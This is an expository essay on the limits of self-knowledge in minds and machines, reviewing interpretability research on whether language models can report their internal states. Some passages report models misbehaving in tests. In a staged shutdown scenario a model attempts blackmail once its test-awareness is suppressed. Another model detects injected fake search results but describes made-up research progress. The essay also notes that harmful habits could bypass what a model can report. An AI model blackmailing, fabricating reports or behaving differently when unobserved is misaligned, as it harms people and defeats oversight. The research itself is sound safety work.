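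People are unlikely to miss what Alexander's machine gives up, because few sensible people believe they are right about everything they think they know. His machine and Reinhardt's are also far better reasoners than any person or computer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) describes a problem with assuming that a mind knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, anyone told the product of two enormous prime numbers would immediately know the two primes, which in practice even a fast computer may be unable to find.

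Ruth can report a motive without knowing which program she is. Many programs could share her ambition, and she could know that she was one of them without knowing which. But if she claims both to have read her complete program and to be certain that she never makes a mistake, at least one of those claims is false.

### Forecasting your own choice

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that reads a forecast of which way it will turn at a fork, then goes the other way. No forecast that the robot reads will be correct, however simple its machinery is. The engineer can still predict its turn perfectly by choosing which forecast to show it and writing down her own prediction where it can't see it.

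Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own text, so it can do the opposite of a forecast about itself without anyone supplying the forecast. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. We can write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops." The checker is wrong about this program. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no checker can be right about every program, whatever property of programs' behavior it checks for, as long as some programs have that property and others don't.

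Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program can still make correct forecasts about itself. An alarm clock can contain an accurate note that it will ring at seven. Even a forecast that changes behavior can be correct if the forecaster allows for the change. Imagine that a second robot reads a forecast of its speed and drives at 10 kilometers per hour minus half that figure. The forecast v is right if

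v = 10 − v/2

which gives v = 6⅔. The first robot has no such solution, because it can only turn left or right and it always picks the one that the forecast leaves out.

Donald MacKay applied this kind of reasoning to human choices in 1960. He argued that even if a person's brain worked like clockwork, no complete prediction of her choice could have an unconditional claim on her belief before she chose. He also claimed that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of the person learning it. Wolpert objects that engineers routinely design control systems that do this, and the second robot shows that the objection is fair. But MacKay has a better argument. Suppose a driver would drive at 50 if she believed a forecast of 50, and at 70 if she ignored it. The forecast is right if she believes it, but she would not be making a mistake by ignoring it, because then it would be wrong.

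Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future state before reaching it. Wolpert complains that some of Popper's premises have no exact meaning, which makes it hard to say what Popper proved. Still, the worry that the prediction would come too late is reasonable, because a machine that simulates itself in complete detail must also simulate the simulation.

People sometimes behave like the contrary robot. A teenager whose father announces that she will order the soup may order something else. But most forecasts people make about their own choices are intentions. When Ana tells the waiter she will have the soup, she is making up her mind, and she gets the soup because she said so.

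The contrary robot also shows that a machine can fail to forecast its actions and still report its motives. Any forecast it reads of its next turn will be wrong, but it could print the rule "I do the opposite of what the forecast tells me," which would be a true and complete explanation of every turn it makes.

### Questions about the answer itself

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, looked for a limit on self-knowledge that would hold under any laws of physics. He noticed that observing, predicting and remembering all involve setting up a device to answer a yes-or-no question and then getting an answer from it.

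Let u be a complete history of the universe. Then X(u) is how someone has set up the device, including the question, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the thing in question, such as the weather at noon. The device can *infer* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

A device that infers the weather can be set up to correctly answer either "Will it be cloudy?" or "Will it be clear?" But Wolpert shows that for every device there is a question it cannot answer correctly. If the question is whether the device's own answer is no, a correct device would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

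In ordinary language, the question is "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" A person who has to reply with yes or no cannot get it right either. Neither a faster computer nor a universe without chance or chaos would help. The result holds even if the device answers after the event or receives the correct answer as an input, because it can have the information and still be unable to reply correctly. The limit exists because the device is part of the universe that the question is about.

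Another device can answer the question that defeats the first. But two devices that people can set up independently cannot both infer each other. If we ask Bob whether Alice is now answering yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is now answering no, they cannot both be right. If Bob answers yes, he is right only if Alice also answers yes, but then she is wrong, because Bob isn't answering no. If Bob answers no, he is right only if Alice also answers no, but then she is wrong, because Bob is answering no. Adding a supervisor who combines their answers doesn't solve the problem, because the three together form a larger device with an answer of its own.

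I know of no stronger claim to universality among these results, since this one applies to people, computers and anything else that gives answers. But it guarantees only that each device has at least one question it cannot answer correctly, and the question used in the proof is about the answer the device is giving at that moment. "Did you take the job for the money?" is a different kind of question, because answering "no" does not make it true that you did.

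### Size and time

A part of a machine also cannot keep track of everything in the whole machine at once. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a role. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by pointing out that the observer has fewer independent parts than the whole system.

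If a machine has twelve on-off switches and four of them serve as its monitor, the monitor can be in 2⁴ = 16 states and the machine in 2¹² = 4,096. Each monitor state is therefore compatible with 256 machine states, which the monitor cannot tell apart. With eleven switches in the monitor, each of its states would still be compatible with two machine states. If all twelve switches belonged to the monitor, its state would match the machine's, but only because the monitor would be the whole machine.

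The argument assumes that the other switches can change while the monitor stays the same. If two switches were wired to always match, the monitor could track both by tracking one. The machine would then have fewer possible states, and the gap would be smaller.

The monitor can still summarize despite the gap. One of its switches could always show correctly whether most of the eight outside switches are on. A motive is probably more like this majority than like the position of one switch, because a person who wants to be in charge on both Monday and Friday does not have the same pattern of brain activity on both days. Reporting such a motive would require a monitor that tracks the right summary, but not a copy of the brain.

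A machine that records its own steps as it runs can also fall behind. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has been writing his life story for a year and has only reached the end of his first day, so he has 364 more days to describe than when he started. Similarly, a machine that needs ten steps to record each of its steps will have recorded only 100 of them after 1,000 steps. A quine avoids this problem because its text stays the same while it prints, whereas the state of a running program changes with every step, including the steps it spends describing itself.

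A machine can obtain a complete description of an earlier state if it pauses while its memory is recorded. Engineers often copy the entire memory of a crashed program to a disk to find out what went wrong. A copy of 16 gigabytes of memory takes up 16 gigabytes of disk. The program could later read the copy a little at a time and learn everything about its state when it stopped. It still would not have a complete description of its present state, which includes the work of reading.

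The delay matters more for a passing thought, which may be gone before the program finds any trace of it, than for a motive that has lasted for months. The motive will usually still be there, so a record from a minute ago is recent enough. People can't save a full record of their brain activity. They remember a small part of what they were thinking, mostly things they attended to, and can add diaries and friends' recollections. Engineers can save every activation of a language model as it runs, but that doesn't show that the model itself can access them.

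The size argument establishes that every mind with a part that monitors the rest will miss something, but not what it will miss. A designer could build the twelve-switch machine so that its monitor tracked the one switch that controls everything else and ignored seven trivial ones. Evolution or training could also produce a monitor that tracked trivial switches and ignored the controlling one. Whether a mind can report its deepest motives therefore depends on how it developed, and we would have to examine the mind to find out.

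## Which of its internal states a language model can put into words

Two founders of artificial intelligence research, including Marvin Minsky, expected machines to know themselves better than people do. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky argued that engineers can wire a machine almost any way they like, while biology constrained how brains are wired. He thought it would be fairly easy to give a machine information about its own workings, but much harder to make it clever enough to understand that information. He also suspected that people evolved to have vague self-images because those who could see their underlying goals might dislike them and change them recklessly.

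In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy sketched a logical language in which a robot could represent facts about its own state of mind. He added that some kinds of self-knowledge that humans lack were already feasible in limited settings. In a later version of the paper, he counted information as conscious if the robot could observe it and learn something about it by doing so.

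McCarthy's robot would store facts about itself as logical statements that it could look up. Nobody writes such statements into a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it can observe any of its own states.

### Why a file of weights is not self-knowledge

A running language model computes with its weights but does not receive them as input. Although the weights are stored in a file on a disk, the model would have to open that file to read them.

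A model that can open files could open the one that holds its own weights. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) examined Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that has 7 billion weights and can take in 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Even if each weight took only one token, Minerva would have to read its file in about 1.7 million parts. Reading the file would not give it privileged access, because any other model could read the same file and learn just as much. It would also have Minsky's difficulty of understanding what it had read.

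A running model has access to its own workings only through their effects on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each position in the text, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of these numbers called the *residual stream*, and the model can use what it computed at earlier positions when it processes later ones.

A language model's account of how it reached an answer is sometimes missing or misleading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the sum, while a parallel route uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and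 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Nisbett and Wilson's participants did much the same when they explained their choices with common knowledge about what influences people. The model had plenty of human explanations of addition to learn from, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the case to choice blindness but caution that researchers have not yet documented this kind of mismatch well enough.

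### The Jacobian lens

A model that cannot describe how it adds may still report other things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for internal states that are ready to be put into words. The paper borrows the idea of a workspace from a theory Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that work in parallel outside awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether a model feels anything.

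Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how activations in one layer tend to affect the words a model produces from then on:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a position. The activations there are a list of numbers, h.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. Mathematicians call this table of rates a *Jacobian*.
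3. Do the same for other positions and for 1,000 texts, and average the tables. This gives one fixed table, J, for the layer.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by J. Then apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
5. Sort the tokens by score.

In symbols, for layer ℓ,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

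readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

where W is the model's own table for converting final-layer numbers into token scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

In a simplified example, suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 would raise the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. These rates of 3 and 1 average 2, so if the activation is 5 in a new text, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 to the score for "spider". The lens uses an average because an activation can raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. It is meant to pick out activations that make the model more likely to produce the word in general, whether or not the model is about to produce it.

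The readout is a list of words, many of which never appear in the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the list included "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Not every word on such a list is a thought. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the lens mixes signals about words the model is about to produce with signals from a few concepts that have wider effects.

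Only about 25 of these word patterns are active above chance at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that a small set of these patterns can reproduce. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they differ from one moment to the next. The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Before that range, the readout is mostly noise, and after it, the readout shows the next word of the output.

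The early layers may hold more content than the lens shows, because it relates each layer to the final one and may work badly across many layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, warns of a related problem, in which content seems to build up with depth only because later layers are closer to the layer the lens was calculated for.

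### Five tests

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space behaves like a workspace, starting with whether the model can report what is in it. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", that word was prominent in the readout. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby", so its report depended on the internal pattern.

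That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had built the lens to find patterns that influence words. In a fairer test, they split the model's whole representation of a concept into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then used each part, at the same strength, to swap one concept for another. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder. The remainder had no effect when they also stopped the concept from getting back into the J-space.

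The second test examined deliberate control. The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and "orange" rose to the top of the readout. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. Instructions to ignore a topic worked only partly. The topic appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear find themselves thinking of one.

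The next experiments tested reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to have identified the animal as an intermediate step before working out the number of legs, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained a little of the pattern for "eight", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

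The readout can also follow a longer calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readout in that order. As in the addition case, the lens shows the result of each step but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance knew that he had remembered his uncle's name on the way to his mother's maiden name, but not how he had retrieved it.

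A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked about the country's capital, language and continent, the model answered for China each time. Over a wider set of questions, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them.

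The network's wiring gives further support. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more of its components are positioned to read or write J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, in some places about a hundred times as many. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled a small group of the components that carry J-space patterns from one position in the text to another, the share of trials in which the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random components did not reduce the rate.

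### Writing Spanish and reporting French

In the fifth test, Gurnee and colleagues examined what the model can do without the workspace. They gave it passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. In the Spanish case, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta.

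When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, its answers about the language changed on essentially every trial, but its writing and its ability to spot an inserted sentence were largely unaffected.

The model therefore uses information about the language in at least two ways. Its report depends on the label "Spanish", not on whatever keeps the model writing Spanish. Normally the two match and the report is correct. If they did not match outside an experiment, the model could describe itself wrongly and still write just as well.

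Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model must track how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46", or "65" after the same change. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" after the change. The results were similar across eleven passages.

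The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position, leaving alone the words the model was about to say. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. When they did this across enough layers, its score on questions with an unstated step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the much smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

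### How close this comes to a human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the workspace theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They think a conscious machine must make selected information available throughout the system and monitor itself. They see clear evidence that Claude does the first and preliminary signs that it does the second. For example, when Claude is told not to think about something but the thought enters the J-space anyway, words such as "damn" often appear beside it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that these words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

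Dehaene and Naccache's first doubt was whether a model has anything like *ignition*, the sudden jump and spread of brain activity when a person becomes aware of a faint image. In response, the Anthropic team fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as the blend changed. From about layer 38, they jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. The team measured this without the J-lens, so it is also the best evidence that something really changes at that depth.

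They also thought 25 concepts was too many, since people can keep only three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 are variations on one idea. After reading only the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in any layer. This is closer to the human limit, although counting items in a person's memory may not measure the same thing as counting patterns in a network.

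Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have cells specialized for the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. They say this matters little to whether machines can be conscious. They think it matters more that brain activity keeps circulating without any input, while a model's activations pass through its layers once for each token and then stop. The layers do work in sequence, and the model rereads its own output, which may partly make up for this. But they doubt that the model has any sense of being the same self over time, because it has no body and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its weights.

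Their commentary came out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, so it is expert criticism but not an independent check of the results. Davide and Collovà used the same lens on Minerva, with questions that assumed a falsehood. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. Removing the lens pattern for the false word restored the right answer in 11 of 25 cases where the readout still contained it, while removing a random pattern never did. This suggests that the lens also picks out patterns that affect answers in a very different model.

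The lens has only one pattern per token, so it can show "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) only as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words in a readout relate to each other, so a list with "spider", "ant" and "eats" leaves unclear which animal is eating. Some lists make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or something they failed to recognize.

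In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed internal patterns for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped restrain it. But removing those patterns also makes the words harder to write, and leaving the test out of its written reasoning may lead the model to a different decision. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model's behavior changed because of its silent thought or because of what it wrote.

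The J-space also affects how models describe experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling, but with part of the J-space removed, it wrote in a flat, mechanical style. The same thing happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to supply language for describing anyone's experience, so the change in style is no reason to think the model was observing an experience of its own.

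### What a model uses but cannot report

A model that does not mention a state may still be able to report it. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams. The readout of the model's internal state contained "fake" and "injection", but its answer ignored the results and described made-up research progress. The model had apparently recognized that the results were fake and could have said so.

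The model uses the length of a line to decide where to break the text, but the number is not in the J-space unless someone asks about it. This resembles the latent ideas that Freud called foreconscious. The parallel routes for addition are a better candidate for something the model uses but cannot report. When asked about them, the model described the schoolbook method instead. One unsuccessful question does not prove that no training or prompting could enable the model to report them.

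Variance measures how much activations change, not how many ideas they carry, so the 90% of variance outside the J-space does not mean that a model cannot report 90% of its thoughts. Much of that variance appears to track grammar and position, and some of it may be reportable in ways the lens misses. Some information that an outsider can extract from activations may also play no role in the model's computation. Davide and Collovà trained a simple classifier that detected truth in Minerva's activations with 77% accuracy, yet removing the pattern it relied on restored none of the right answers. Their general warning is sound, although their comparison is weaker than they suggest because removing a signal about truth is an odd way to make a model more truthful.

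The similarity to the cognitive unconscious is fairly close. The joggers misjudged a hill only when they answered in words, and the model wrote Spanish but reported French. Both had accurate information that their answers did not use, although in the model's case this happened only because researchers had interfered. In both cases, the way the system is arranged explains why the answer was wrong.

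The resemblance to Freud's unconscious is much weaker. None of these experiments found a process that detects an unwelcome thought and keeps it out of the J-space. When researchers told a model not to think about something, the thought usually appeared there anyway.

What a model can report also seems easier to change than what a person can report. Asking a model about line length was enough to bring line length into the J-space, and training can make more lasting changes. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a small model, Ouro-2.6B, carried a readable label for a passage's language mostly when the task required it, while a version trained further on reasoning carried the label all the time.

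Training could also move a motive out of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues point out that well-practiced behavior can bypass this workspace, and that a harmful habit might do so if training reinforced it enough. The habit could then shape everything the model did, while the workspace contained only the reasons the model had learned to give.

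## Whether language models notice changes to their own internal states

The model answered "rugby" after researchers swapped out its "soccer" pattern, but it could have done so without noticing that it was thinking of anything or that someone had changed the thought. People also sometimes blurt out a word before they notice it was on their mind. To find out whether a model can notice such a change, researchers alter its internal state and ask it whether anything has happened.

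### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called his method *concept injection* and tried it on nine Claude models. It works like this:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations in one layer just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same with many other words and average the results. Subtract the average from the activations for "bread". This leaves a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents bread without whatever all the requests have in common.
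3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On some trials, add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream in the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer. On other trials, add nothing.

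In symbols,

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + α × v

where a is the recorded activations, h is what the model computes in the new conversation, and α is the strength of the injection. Suppose the layer had only three numbers. If they were 3, 1 and 5 for "bread" and averaged 1, 1 and 2 for the other words, v would be (2, 0, 3). At strength 2, the researcher would add 4, 0 and 6 to the model's activations.

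The question is worded the same whether or not there is an injection, so nobody could tell the two kinds of trial apart by reading it.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Three of these are that the description is *accurate*, *grounded* in the state it describes, and influenced by that state *internally*. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may have learned to say so in training, in which case the description isn't grounded. The internal criterion excludes descriptions that a model infers from its own earlier answers. For example, a model that keeps mentioning bread might conclude from its answers that it is obsessed with bread, but any reader could conclude the same.

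His last criterion is a *metacognitive representation*, or meta-representation. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". This answer meets the other three criteria, but the model need not have registered anything about itself before it said the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought. Making a model more inclined to say "bread" does not by itself make it say "yes", so the model seems to need a further step to get from the disturbance to the answer. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence and that he did not find the meta-representation itself.

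### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. To succeed, it had to recognize the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

In one example, Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters. The model immediately reported noticing an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details. The experiment could confirm only that the model had detected something and roughly what it was.

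He checked several simpler explanations. To test whether the vectors made the model say yes to everything, he asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the vectors did not increase the number of yeses. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about bread, he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported an injection on 18% of 50 trials. Vectors of random numbers had to be much stronger before the model noticed them, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

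The model was much worse at recognizing injected thoughts when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized an injected thought.

In another experiment, he asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer for it, such as "bread" for a sentence that had nothing to do with food. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he injected the bread vector into the activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect.

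The choice blindness experimenters switched the photograph without changing the person's memory, whereas Lindsey kept the word and changed the model's record of what it had been about to say. The model evidently used that record rather than relying only on whether the word suited the sentence. The effect was strongest in a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injections, so models may have several narrow abilities of this kind instead of one general ability to inspect themselves.

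### Signals that don't reach the answer

Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the test on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped injecting it before they asked about it. They had written that exchange in advance, so the text contained no clue. The model could detect the injection only from traces in what it had computed earlier.

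At first, the model seemed unable to notice the injection. The probability that it would say yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then used a simpler method related to the Jacobian lens, applying the model's last step to the activations of earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in the layers around the 60th of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three.

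With an informative prompt, the model's answer reflected much of this signal. The researchers added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was then 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. If the document had only persuaded the model that it could introspect, false alarms should have risen too, but they hardly did.

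But other prompts had effects that are hard to explain. The model did best when researchers gave it a page of meaningless filler and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well when they wrongly told it that they might have retrained its weights as when they correctly told it about changes to its activations, so it doesn't seem to identify what kind of change it is detecting. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

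### How a model could detect an injection

Later training seems to produce both the ability to detect injected thoughts and some of the denials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma3-27B that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. To see when this changed, they tested published copies of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, from several stages of its training. The model still could not tell the difference after learning to imitate good answers, but it began to after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to make the better of two answers to the same request relatively more likely. False alarms then fell to nearly zero, while the model still detected some real injections.

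Training the model to prefer one answer to another led it to detect injections, though nobody had intended this. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect, and the subject of the answers made little difference. It is still unclear why learning from comparisons has this side effect.

Training also teaches many assistants to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed from Gemma's activations a direction involved in refusing requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. So a trained assistant's denial that it noticed a change is weak evidence that it detected nothing.

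Macar and colleagues also traced the steps inside Gemma. Soon after the layer with the injection, patterns they call *evidence carriers* respond to the disturbance, and different concepts activate different carriers. The carriers all suppress the same set of *gates* in later layers. These gates normally make the model answer "no", so suppressing them lets it answer "yes".

To find these patterns, the researchers used a separately trained approximation of parts of the model, which may not match what the model does. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by studying *attention heads*, the model's own components for carrying information from one position in a text to another. They gave three smaller models a text with ten labeled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for that word's label or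 "none". They scored only the start of the answer, so a model couldn't rely on anything it had already written.

Averaged over six sets of labels, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. Some results were much lower than these averages. For example, one Llama model answered "none" correctly only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in a random order. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with concepts chosen at random.

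One group of heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and another helped choose which position. When the researchers reset the first group to its undisturbed values and left the second alone, the model tended to answer "none", although the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore contain fairly detailed information about a change to its own state and still report that there was none, because different components influence whether it reports a change.

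### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's 20% includes only trials in which Claude both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, with 821 concepts and two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, but it never named more than 13.9% correctly. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, though only 30 trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama had no injection. A post titled *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with the same model, so the result evidently depends on the details of the test.

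When Qwen detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models' wrong answers were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly identified the concept, their mistakes should have been close to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in the content by other means. A model that answers "bread" may do so because the injected vector is still steering its output toward bread. Correct answers became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model replied. In another test, they made the model output the concept word earlier in the conversation. In Qwen, this raised the share of concepts named correctly by up to 17.7 percentage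 points, but raised the share of injections detected by at most 11.4 points. Macar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma detects and names injections by largely separate mechanisms.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

The results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. They gave their model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Its late layers favored the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and with the best prompt the researchers recovered 1.66 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection may make its own concept more probable without the model recognizing anything. The model had to answer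 with a number, so making it more likely to say the word "death" would not have been enough to produce the right answer. But the injection might also have made the model more likely to choose the number next to "death" in the list.

### A push towards "yes"

Some models that appear to detect injections are only more inclined to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured this in the small model Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. A strong injection in the first layer raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points when the researchers asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 points when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's apparent accuracy at detecting the injection was 97.3%, after an adjustment for its usual preference for "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects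 correlated at 0.999. *Introspection or Entropy*, a post that applies a similar test to other open models, concludes that they don't meet Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation.

This explanation seems complete for Llama 8B but works less well for larger models. Lindsey found no such effect in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in Qwen or Llama 405B. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them in one direction and then the other. If one direction pushes the model towards "yes", the opposite direction should push it towards "no". Gemma detected both directions in 23.3% of the pairs.

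A subtler bias may remain, because disturbing a model seems to make it more willing to agree to things it is unsure about. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at one of the best settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar effect with factual questions that confused their model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, injections changed those answers more than the answers about injections. Only detection beyond what this bias would produce is evidence of introspection.

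Hahami and colleagues also found better evidence by asking questions that a model can't get right just by saying yes. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 8B which one. Its accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in an early layer.

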